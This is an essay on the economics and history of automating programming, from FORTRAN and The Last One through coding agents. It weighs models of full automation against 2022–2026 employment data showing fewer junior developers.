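There is some reason to think AI will spread outwards from coding. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a sequence of steps and find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Each time work passes between AI and a person, somebody has to explain or check it, so letting AI do a step can save effort overall even when a person would do that step better. In software, an agent that has written a change might also test and deploy it, even if an engineer would test it better.

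New tasks may not sustain demand for programmers either. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model that people are better than machines at new tasks. That was reasonable for power looms, which could not take on new jobs such as driving trains. But a general AI system might learn a new task as soon as someone has described it, and another agent can attempt the most obvious new task in programming, supervising agents.

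Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can eventually do any work given enough computing, and computing grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Science and energy production are examples of bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

He argues that every bottleneck gets automated. Suppose people keep checking software while AI writes more and more of it. The number of people is fixed, so unchecked software piles up and each hour of checking becomes more valuable. At some point it becomes worth using computing to do the checking, however much it takes. Scarcity makes bottleneck workers well paid in Gans and Goldfarb's model, and here it also makes it worthwhile to automate their work. Allen similarly argues that weavers' high wages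 made the power loom worth developing.

People can still work in Restrepo's economy, and their wages don't fall to zero. But nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to do the same work with computing, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow. Labour's share of income tends towards zero. He expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI, which leaves plenty of room for particular occupations to lose. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

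Other models reach similar conclusions from different assumptions, which show where programming might differ from other work. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy approaches full automation as long as data on every task keeps growing without bound. Code is plentiful on the internet, but there is much less data on what one particular hospital needs from its booking system, so deciding what software should do might take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption about how much computing each task requires. Tasks that people find easy, like walking and handling objects, often require far more computing than mathematics or logic. If physical bottlenecks require enough computing, people could keep doing them for a very long time and labour would keep a share of income, though this would help plumbers more than programmers.

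All these results are about the long run, and none comes with a date. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) has a formula that at least shows how the end might look. A job disappears only when AI can do all its core tasks. If AI can do a given share of all tasks, and a job's tasks are a random selection of them, the chance of full automation is that share multiplied by itself once for each core task. For jobs with ten core tasks:

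| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs that still need a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |

Most of the job losses come as AI takes over the last tenth of the tasks. But in practice AI does not take over tasks at random. If it takes over neighbouring steps together, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues find, whole jobs would disappear sooner than the formula implies. Total pay could also fall well before the number of jobs does, because people would be doing less and less of the work in each job.

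So optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about whether some necessary part of software work will still require people. As long as it does, whether jobs grow depends on Bessen's elasticity of demand. Evidence from cotton, steel and cars can't show how long people will be needed, because machines in those industries never came close to doing all the work.

### Why electric factories took forty years to pay

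Even if AI could do most of the work, companies might need a long time to benefit from it. The usual precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gain in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

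The old factories ran on a central steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, owners built upwards to keep the shafts short, and a whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine on it was in use. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors put a large one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

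The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also repair or move one machine without stopping the others. But the change required a new building, and owners had little reason to tear down an old one that still stood. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories.

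Adding an AI assistant to an otherwise unchanged software team looks a lot like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor. The team writes code faster, but the code still has to go through the same reviewers and the same monthly release. To gain more, a company might have to write much more exact specifications, automate most of its tests and save human review for risky changes. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model, returns can also get worse before they get better as AI improves, because a company may have to reorganise several steps at once.

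Software firms shouldn't need forty years, though. They have no buildings to replace, developers took up AI within about three years, and a new company can start with the new methods at once. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) notes that computers raised productivity much faster than steam had, and that AI may be faster still. But constant changes in the tools could slow software firms down. A factory owner in 1920 knew what an electric motor would do for the next twenty years, but a company that redesigns its work around this year's agents may have to do it again next year.

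Customers may adjust more slowly than software firms. A hospital that can suddenly afford ten times as much software must still work out what it needs, retrain its staff and get approval. Elasticity is therefore likely to be lower at first than later. If it were 0.5 for the first five years and 2 after that, employment in the worked example would fall to 0.82 before rising to 1.47. Economists might later conclude that the tool created jobs, but a programmer laid off in the second year would have had to find other work during the slump.

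### Who gets the gain

Technology can raise the value of someone's work without raising their pay. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, a 1960s study that Acemoglu and Johnson discuss alongside Ricardo's chapter, the historian E. P. Thompson argued that early factory workers gained so little partly because they had no power. Most could not vote or legally form a union, while nobody enforced the law against factory owners who colluded against their workers. Thompson wrote that going into a mill meant falling to the position of "a servant or a 'hand'".

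Bargaining matters because an employer and a worker would often both accept a range of pay. Suppose a company would lose $400,000 a year without the one engineer who understands its payments system, and she could earn $150,000 elsewhere. Any salary between the two is better for both than parting. AI could raise the upper figure, since her approval now lets through ten times as much code. It could also lower that figure, if an agent can explain the system to a new engineer in a week. Where her salary falls in the range depends on things like whether she can threaten to leave, whether her colleagues would support her, and whether the company's competitors have agreed not to hire her.

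Workers' power can't explain everything that happened in cotton. Weavers had less of it in 1795 than factory workers had in 1850, yet they did very well while yarn was plentiful. British workers gained the vote and stronger unions in the second half of the nineteenth century, at about the same time as new tasks became common, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the rise in wages. Bargaining probably matters most when the work is still needed and workers and employers have to divide the proceeds. It would help a programmer much less if an agent could do the same work for a tenth of the price.

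Thompson cared at least as much about the control over their working day that weavers gave up when they entered a mill. Acemoglu and Johnson worry that AI will make it cheaper for employers to watch people closely. Programmers have usually had considerable freedom in how they work. An engineer who spends the day approving an agent's changes leaves a record of how long each approval took, and a manager who wants more releases will be tempted to use that record.

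## Earlier attempts to automate programming, and the forecasts made about them

People have been trying to automate programming for almost as long as they have been doing it. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (Shrager, Pitman and Golec, 2026) reports that in the 1950s "automatic programming" was the usual name for what a compiler does. These attempts are a closer comparison for AI's effect on programming than looms or electric motors, because they changed the same occupation. Several of the people involved also recorded what they expected to happen.

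### What a compiler took over

Early programmers wrote in the machine's own numeric codes, often in octal, which counts in eights instead of tens. Grace Hopper, a mathematician who had programmed for the US Navy at Harvard, became so used to octal in her next job that her bank account wouldn't balance. Hopper (1978) recalls in *Keynote Address* that her brother, a banker, needed several evenings to find out that she had sometimes been subtracting in octal.

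Programmers kept useful routines, such as one for calculating sines, in notebooks and copied them into new programs by hand. They then had to adjust every memory address in the copy to fit its new position. Grace Hopper says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980) that programmers could neither copy nor add reliably, and that a carelessly written B could be misread as 13. The computer was good at both tasks, so she studied how she put a program together and made the computer follow the same steps. Her compiler, A-0, was running by May 1952.

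Later compilers translated whole programs from a readable language into machine instructions. IBM released the best known of them, FORTRAN, in April 1957 for its 704, a large scientific computer. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, show how a programmer could calculate a root of a quadratic equation with one line:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

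The compiler determined the order of the steps. It calculated B/2.0 only once, although the expression appeared twice, and it squared the number by multiplication because the general routine for powers was slower. But it couldn't check whether the equation was the right one for the problem.

The cost of programmers gave IBM a good financial reason to pay for this work, just as the weavers' high pay had made it worth developing a machine to do some of their work. Backus (1981) estimates in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that in 1954 a computer centre spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the budget.

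### The priesthood and its reasons

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, later described many programmers of the period as a "priesthood". In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), he says they welcomed simple aids for clerical drudgery but met plans to open programming to more people with "hostility and derision". They thought no mechanical process could write an efficient program. This example supports argument (a), that experts dismissed a tool that later succeeded, better than the reviews of the Macintosh do.

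People also told Hopper that computers could only do arithmetic, so they couldn't write programs. She took 200 copies of a paper about her compiler to a conference in Pittsburgh and brought about half of them home. A year later, Harry Kahrimanian used an improved version of the compiler to build a program that did calculus, and people said that was impossible too.

Some of the resistance came from managers. To win a budget for a business compiler, Hopper's team showed that they could replace the English words in a small program with French or German ones, since the computer only had to match different patterns. But management thought it obvious that a computer built in Philadelphia couldn't understand French, and the team spent four months promising to use only English. Some of the intended users weren't keen either. Fran Allen, whose first job at IBM in 1957 was to teach FORTRAN to the company's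 scientists, says in Computerworld's *Father of Fortran programming language dies* that they "weren't very happy" about having to learn it.

Backus acknowledged in 1981 that the sceptics had some good reasons for doubt. Earlier systems, including those of 1953, had made the computer run five to ten times slower, and their promoters had described these clumsy clerical programs as almost human in their understanding. Backus thought that users might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

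Backus's main example of prejudice is also weaker than he makes it sound. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler for algebraic formulas running at MIT by January 1954, and Backus blames the priesthood for its neglect. But the compiler slowed programs about tenfold and ran on only one computer, and Backus says in the same essay that good systems could stay obscure just because they were written for one-of-a-kind machines. He calls his impressions "definitely biased", and he had already found one serious mistake in his memory. For years he said that a demonstration of the MIT compiler had given his team the idea of using algebra in FORTRAN, until his own 1954 letter showed that they had thought of it before they saw the demonstration.

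The scorn faded once FORTRAN worked. In April 1958, a year after its release, over half of the 26 IBM 704 sites surveyed were using FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Many programmers must have changed their minds, as developers have recently done about AI agents.

In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Haldar tells this story as a lesson for people who resist AI. But he also mentions a 1965 briefing in which Honeywell admitted that a highly skilled programmer could still write more efficient code by hand than a compiler could produce from COBOL, the main business language. Honeywell asked how many such programmers an ordinary company had. As with the graphical interface, the experts could be right about their own work but still be a poor guide for other people.

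### How well the FORTRAN team forecast its own results

The team made two predictions about FORTRAN that Backus could check within about a year of its release.

| Forecast | Result by 1958 |
|---|---|
| Coding and debugging would shrink to less than one-fifth of the old task | The cost per working instruction fell to about one-fourth |
| Programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones | Users found that they did |

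Both forecasts were good, though Backus later said the second was based more on faith than on knowledge. The cost figure comes from Backus (1958), *Automatic Programming*. Most users couldn't say what programming cost them, so he took the figure from one company that wrote programs under contract and had kept careful records of both methods.

Popular accounts make the gains sound larger. Haldar says that about 50 FORTRAN statements could replace 1,000 machine instructions, a ratio of 1 to 20. This resembles a single job that Backus and colleagues described in 1957, in which 47 statements produced about 1,000 instructions. The programmer wrote it in four hours, after a one-day course and some time with the manual, and thought it might have taken three days by hand. Backus and his colleagues warned that one job chosen by the people who built a system is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.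 A year later, Backus reported an average ratio of 1 to 7. Haldar also says that FORTRAN generated over half of all code running on IBM computers, but Backus's estimate covered only the 704, and the sites he counted had 66 of those.

Although a FORTRAN program could be one-seventh as long, the total cost of solving a problem fell by only about 40% to 55%, because somebody still had to pay for the computer time to run it. Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three-quarters of the total cost under the old method. If a $100 job included $75 of programming, FORTRAN would have cut the programming to about $19 and the total to $44. If programming had been $50, the total would have fallen to about $63.

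People also began to write programs that they would never have attempted by hand. One, which proved theorems in geometry, was expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions, and people working on such programs felt that writing them without FORTRAN would be virtually impossible. The historian Zepcevski argues that compilers were a response to the growing complexity of software and then sped up that growth, because more people could write programs and the programs could be more elaborate. Programmers then had more to do, because they had to check that those programs worked.

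### The Last One

In February 1981 the British magazine Personal Computer World reported that a program called The Last One might be the last program a human would ever write. It was written by David James, a businessman who had gone bankrupt while building an artificial intelligence system, with backing from Scotty Bambury, who ran a tyre company.

With The Last One, the user built a flowchart by choosing steps from menus, such as reading a file or asking for a number (Tebbutt, 1981, *The Last One*). The software prompted the user for any missing details and then generated the program in BASIC, a language common on small computers. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw were between 100 and 200 lines long and took five or six minutes to generate. In April, Tebbutt told a conference that The Last One could mark "the beginning of a new era in computing" (Tebbutt, 1981, *Development of The Last One*).

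Tebbutt also predicted that anyone who only wrote code from other people's designs would have to find different work, but that cheap software would expand the market so much that computing professionals as a whole would have better prospects. The Last One turned out to be a useful aid that came nowhere near writing every program people wanted, and it is long obsolete. Jobs for programmers did increase, as Tebbutt predicted, but the product he expected to cause the increase had almost nothing to do with it.

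James's own description includes the reason it couldn't replace programmers. He wrote that the code was free of bugs but that a program could still fail if the design was faulty, and the user had to supply the design. James hoped that a future version would ask people what they needed and design the system itself. That is close to what people now ask of a coding agent, but in 1981 he had no way to build it. In the 1980s, other companies sold computer-aided software engineering tools, some of which generated code from diagrams. These had the same limitation, because somebody had to draw the right diagram.

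The consultant James Martin made a broader forecast at about the same time in his book *Application Development Without Programmers*. He thought computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that users would have to build many of their own applications. Much of this came true, notably with spreadsheets. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, says that people outside the occupation now do a huge amount of what was once called programming. But professional programmers stayed in demand. The historical study *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* describes worries about finding suitable programmers in the 1950s and a worldwide shortage of technology workers in the 1990s.

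### Fewer programmers and more developers

DeLong gives approximate numbers for people who did this kind of work over ninety years:

| Year | Number | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Perhaps 2,000 | Wirers of calculating and tabulating machines |
| 1965 | 80,000 | Coders |
| 1995 | 500,000 | Computer programmers |
| 2025 | 2.5 million | 250,000 computer programmers and 2.25 million software developers |

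The total grew by about 6% a year from 1965 to 1995 and by between 5% and 6% a year from 1995 to 2025, while the tools improved enormously. But the number of people called computer programmers halved in the second period. An optimist can use the growth in the total to support argument (b), that expert work will continue, and a pessimist can use the decline in people with that job title to support argument (c), that people will lose the value of a skill.

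Part of the change is only in the name. DeLong describes the programmer of 1995 as someone who translated a fairly exact business requirement into code, managing memory and working around faults in the tools. A developer in 2025 combines existing services, deploys the result and may have to get up at night when it breaks. Some people moved from one kind of work to the other without changing employers, while others may have left the occupation, and the totals don't distinguish between them.

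The choice of which job titles to count also affects how fast the occupation seems to have grown. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted a little over half a million programmers in the mid-1990s, which agrees with DeLong's figure. But it listed systems analysts and computer engineers separately, and together they outnumbered the programmers. If 400,000 of them did what software developers do now, the 1995 total would be about 900,000, and the growth to 2.5 million in 2025 would be less than threefold instead of fivefold. The 2025 figure may be too high. In May 2023 the bureau's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, found about 1.7 million software developers and 120,000 programmers.

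Even the lower figures show strong growth, so compilers and their successors didn't eliminate the occupation. The figures are less useful for predicting who will get the new jobs. Someone who programmed for a living in 1995 had no guarantee of working as a developer in 2025, just as a cotton spinner had no guarantee of becoming a weaver.

### Whether past false alarms make this one false

In October 2025, 33 researchers met at Shonan in Japan to discuss AI and the future of programming tools. *The Future of Development Environments with AI Foundation Models* includes a statement by nine of them that AI is an "evolution" of software engineering, not a revolution. They note that people also expected compilers, open-source libraries (collections of free, ready-made code) and integrated development environments (editors with built-in tools for testing and debugging) to replace software engineers.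 Each time, engineers built larger systems instead.

The nine also gave reasons specific to AI. They argued that prompts can't yet replace source code, because a prompt may not produce the same program every time, as source code does. AI tools that do well on a new project may struggle with a huge old one. Agents also need people to coordinate them when nobody is sure what the software should do. Most of these are limits of 2025 tools and could weaken as the tools improve. The group reached its view through three days of discussion, without new measurements. It conceded that AI affects a wider range of tasks than many earlier advances did. Another group at the meeting imagined 2050, when people would change software just by using it, though the report describes that exercise as mostly science fiction.

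Narayanan and Kapoor, whom DeLong quotes, add COBOL and the database language SQL to the list of tools that people hoped would let others do the work of software engineers. With compilers, libraries, development environments and The Last One, that makes six false alarms. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened in *n* similar trials as 1/(*n* + 2), if nothing else is known about it. After six false alarms, the chance that the seventh is real would be one in eight, which is low but still worth preparing for when an occupation could be lost.

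The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and these mostly weren't. All six tools left people to decide what the program should do and to debug it when it did something else, so six trials provide little more evidence than one. If the six count as a single trial, the formula gives one in three. Neither number is a serious forecast for AI, but the difference between them shows how much the argument depends on counting similar tools as separate trials.

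Programming's survival of earlier automation doesn't show that it will survive AI, because an occupation about to disappear has also survived every earlier threat. A handloom weaver in 1800 could have correctly pointed out that spinning machines had raised his pay. People who warn that AI threatens programmers can't just say that it is different, since Tebbutt said much the same about The Last One. They have to explain what the difference is and why it matters.

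### What the user leaves unsaid

In *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (2022), Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues asked whether an AI coding tool is a kind of compiler. Both turn a higher-level description of a program into lower-level code. But programmers can rely on a compiler almost completely, and most never read its output. They had to read, check and often correct Copilot's code, and the same request could produce different code the next day. Compilers also report errors that help people improve what they have written, which the AI tools of 2022 didn't do.

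Some of these differences have shrunk. A coding agent can now run its code, read the error messages and try again. Sarkar and colleagues themselves said the varying output wasn't a fundamental limitation.

A more lasting difference is how each tool handles details the user leaves out. Hopper said in 1952 that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define, and compilers still require that complete definition. Suppose a dentist wants a program that lets patients cancel appointments, but doesn't say whether they can cancel an hour beforehand or who should get the free slot. A FORTRAN programmer would have had to settle both questions before the program could work. The Last One could prompt the user only for details its flowchart required. A language model can choose an answer without telling the dentist, who may find out only when a patient complains.

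The model can guess wrong, which is a reason to keep paying for people who know enough to notice. But settling such questions was a part of the programmer's job that no compiler could do, and if the model's guesses become good enough, the dentist may not need a programmer at all. The history of compilers is little help in judging how likely that is.

Earlier tools also didn't get steadily better at design or debugging. In the job with 47 statements, FORTRAN accepted the first version, which produced wrong results, and the programmer had to study the output to find his mistake. FORTRAN II, in 1958, let people build programs from separate parts that they could test independently, but it still couldn't detect when a program calculated something other than what they intended. Even at the compiler's own job, progress was slow. Backus says that later compilers didn't make programs as efficient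 as FORTRAN did until the late 1960s. Programmers could therefore learn which work the compiler didn't do and build a career on it.

Researchers did try to build tools with more built-in knowledge of programming. MIT developed KBEmacs in the early 1980s. It let programmers ask in simplified English for standard patterns, such as a search through a list, and combined them into a working program. Five commands were enough to produce a program that printed a repair report. But the developers had to write each pattern by hand. KBEmacs had only a few dozen, while a practical tool would have needed many hundreds, and they eventually abandoned the project. They had made a better forecast than Tebbutt, predicting that it would be a long time before a computer could fully match an expert programmer.

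In 2026, Shrager and colleagues got KBEmacs running again from a printout of its code. Claude Code did much of the detailed work, although KBEmacs was written in an obsolete language for a kind of computer that hardly anyone still has. Nobody had to give Claude Code a pattern for this. It is only one project, and people directed it, but it shows why KBEmacs's failure is a poor guide to what AI can do now. AI coding tools went from autocomplete to agents in about four years, and compilers never took over new parts of programmers' work that quickly.

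### Ninety per cent of the code

A few forecasts about AI are specific enough to check already. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do, at least for a while.

The first deadline was too early for the software industry as a whole. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 21% of respondents didn't use AI tools. If all developers produced equal amounts of code, and AI wrote every line for those who used it, AI's share would still have been only 79%. To reach 90%, each AI user would also have had to produce about 2.4 times as much code as each non-user. That is hard to believe for mid-2025, when most developers didn't yet use agents.

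The second deadline is harder to judge. By February 2026, engineers at major technology companies were telling Nolan that they had stopped writing code. Amodei's forecast was close for those teams, and closer than the view of people who had dismissed it as absurd. But 17% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey still didn't use AI, so "essentially all" was too strong for the whole industry. Other companies were following, but more slowly than he predicted.

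The score also depends on what counts as code written by AI. One company might count every suggestion a developer accepted, while another counts only the lines that survive review. An agent that writes wordy code raises AI's share of the code without doing more of the work.

By late 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 704s that could run it, so in one sense a machine was already writing most of the code. Compilers now produce nearly all machine instructions, yet the number of people who make software has grown many times over. People were still needed because a compiler couldn't decide what to build or find a mistake in the design. A high percentage of AI-written code would be a greater threat to programmers' jobs if agents could do those things too.

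## What has happened to software work since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many economists who study AI and jobs measure changes from that month. The date is a convenient approximation, because GitHub Copilot was already on sale and coding agents became common only in 2025. Most of the employment figures therefore cover a long period when programmers used autocomplete and chat, and a short one when they used agents.

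### AI's share of the code

In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Anthropic gave the figure in a securities filing, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic had given a much lower figure for the second quarter, when contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If both figures measured the same thing, output would have grown more than fivefold in three months. That is hard to believe, so either the agents were writing far more code for each useful change or the company had changed how it counted.

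Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what an eightfold increase in code meant for research at Anthropic. The gain in research must be smaller than eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and concise as the code people wrote before 2025. Under that assumption, the gain from coding agents was more than double in every model he used. Some of his colleagues disagree.

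His assumption about quality is optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which open-source developers kept only 44% of the code that agents produced in the changes they saved. The developers had volunteered to be logged, so the figure may not be typical. Even the code they kept may not be worth much. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, all for features that customers wanted, and an agent now writes 800. If 250 of those lines are for the same features, 350 are for tests and 200 are for a chart that the engineer looks at once, customers get the same features as before, though better tested. People also tend to write the most valuable code first, so the extra code they request when agents make it easier to produce will usually be worth less.

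### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better measure of an AI company's output is how fast its models improve. METR staff examined this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

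One analysis concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
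| The index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. So engineers who now produce many times as much code are improving their product about twice as fast.

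The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, the kind agents do best.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that deciding what to build and being responsible for the result limit what AI can add, but the finding may not carry over to most software work. AI researchers can score a new model on tests automatically, while a hospital with a new booking system has to wait and see whether patients can use it.

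Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, possibly less than a year away. The extrapolation extends about one year of faster progress, at a rate that METR couldn't measure precisely. But if it is right, employment figures from 2026 would be a poor guide to employment in 2028.

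### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study, uses these records to track employment by age and occupation. It ranks occupations by exposure, the economists' term for how much of the work AI could do, and compares the more exposed with the less exposed. The August 2026 revision includes data up to June.

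They find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. For every 100 young people who worked in each group in November 2022, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and 110 in the others, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

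These figures cover many occupations, including customer service. For software developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in July 2026, shows large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in all older groups. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment among young developers.

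The youngest workers lost ground mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or were dismissed. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a company might prefer to cut hiring because dismissals require severance pay, hurt morale, and remove people whose knowledge of the business makes AI useful. If ten of a company's hundred developers leave each year and it replaces only five, its development staff shrinks by 5% a year without layoffs.

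Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026). French records on permanent jobs also show fewer young people being hired into jobs exposed to AI, and fewer of their contracts being ended. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain.

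The evidence is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs did not decline more at Danish workplaces that adopted AI than at those that didn't, and another study linked the adoption of GitHub Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Growing companies may both buy Copilot and hire beginners, so the link doesn't prove that Copilot created the jobs. The American result could have a similar problem, because a company that is cutting costs may adopt AI and stop hiring juniors at the same time.

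Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, avoid calling their results the effect of AI. The employment gap for young workers shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results have the same direction but depend more on the details of the method.

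Their revision also suggests why age might matter. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. A new graduate may know how to write a sorting routine, but a developer with ten years at a bank also knows which of its old programs breaks at the end of the month, and nobody has written that down for a model to learn from. This explanation is plausible, though the pattern could change if companies let agents read years of their internal messages and incident records.

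### The whole occupation is still growing

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, studies the total number of coding jobs using the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. It defines "coders" by how important programming is to their occupation, a group that makes up about 3.7% of all workers. Less than half of them are software developers and computer programmers. The rest include web developers, database administrators and some physicists.

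| Growth in coder employment per year | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries with many coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Part of this slowdown occurred because the industries that employ coders were growing more slowly. To remove that part, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept coders as a constant share of its staff. If a bank cuts its total staff by 10%, for example, only a cut of more than 10% in its coders counts as specific to coders. After this adjustment, growth in coding jobs was still about three percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT. Over a little more than three years, that adds up to nearly a tenth fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been.

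Narayanan and Kapoor think software employment is stronger than these results suggest, because the method can't count self-employed people and AI makes it easier to start a business. They may be right, but a laid-off developer who registers a company and earns little from it would also count as self-employed.

A separate Federal Reserve note (2026) found no significant labour-market effect of AI adoption in firms' job postings, and called this unsurprising this early. Both results can be true, because a study of firms in general could easily miss a change concentrated in one occupation. Crane and Soto chose coders because they expected any effect to appear there first.

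More recent figures suggest that demand has recovered only for experienced people. Tech Times UK reported in October 2026 that American software listings were up 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code showing that postings for beginner developers have fallen 27% in four years, while senior pay has jumped. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Voss, 2026) cites the investment firm SignalFire's finding that entry-level hiring since 2019 had fallen by 65% at big technology companies and 75% at early-stage startups. Engineers nevertheless rose from 46% to 55% of hires.

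Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, that recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering had an unemployment rate of about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have a job. Colleges say most of their computing graduates eventually find work, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. After hundreds of unsuccessful applications, one graduate was hired by a civil engineering firm that wanted an AI "evangelist". Counts of developers could miss jobs like this one, depending on the job title.

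The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that software developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000 a year. If the pay figures are not adjusted for inflation, developers' buying power fell, since American consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over those years.

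Average pay can also rise just because employers stop hiring beginners. A team of seven senior developers on $160,000 and three juniors on $100,000 has an average salary of $142,000. If one junior leaves and nobody replaces them, the average rises to about $146,700 without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment so far has been mainly in employment rather than base pay, but base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are a large part of income at big technology companies.

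### Interest rates, pandemic hiring, taxes and offshoring

Several other things happened to software companies at about the same time, and each could explain part of the fall in junior hiring. The studies account for some of these better than others.

Interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay developers now for products that would earn money years later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after controlling for each occupation's exposure to the increases. The gap also kept widening well after rates peaked. Meng and Chen tried a similar check with public data and could not rule out interest rates as an explanation. Hiring may respond slowly to borrowing costs, but it is difficult to explain this way why the gap grew between 2025 and 2026.

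Pandemic hiring is a stronger explanation for the early years. Companies hired heavily as more activity moved online, so some decline was likely afterwards, and software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Crane and Soto got nearly the same result when they excluded data from January 2020 to June 2021, and a somewhat smaller slowdown when they excluded 2022 and 2023 instead. But they also note that the total number of coders is still fairly close to its 2016 to 2019 trend. If companies had simply hired early, employment would have risen above that trend and then drifted back, which is similar to what happened.

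Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022, young people in jobs exposed to AI had already lost what they had gained on their peers during the pandemic. Their later decline took them below where they had stood before the pandemic. With the broadest set of controls, however, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines.

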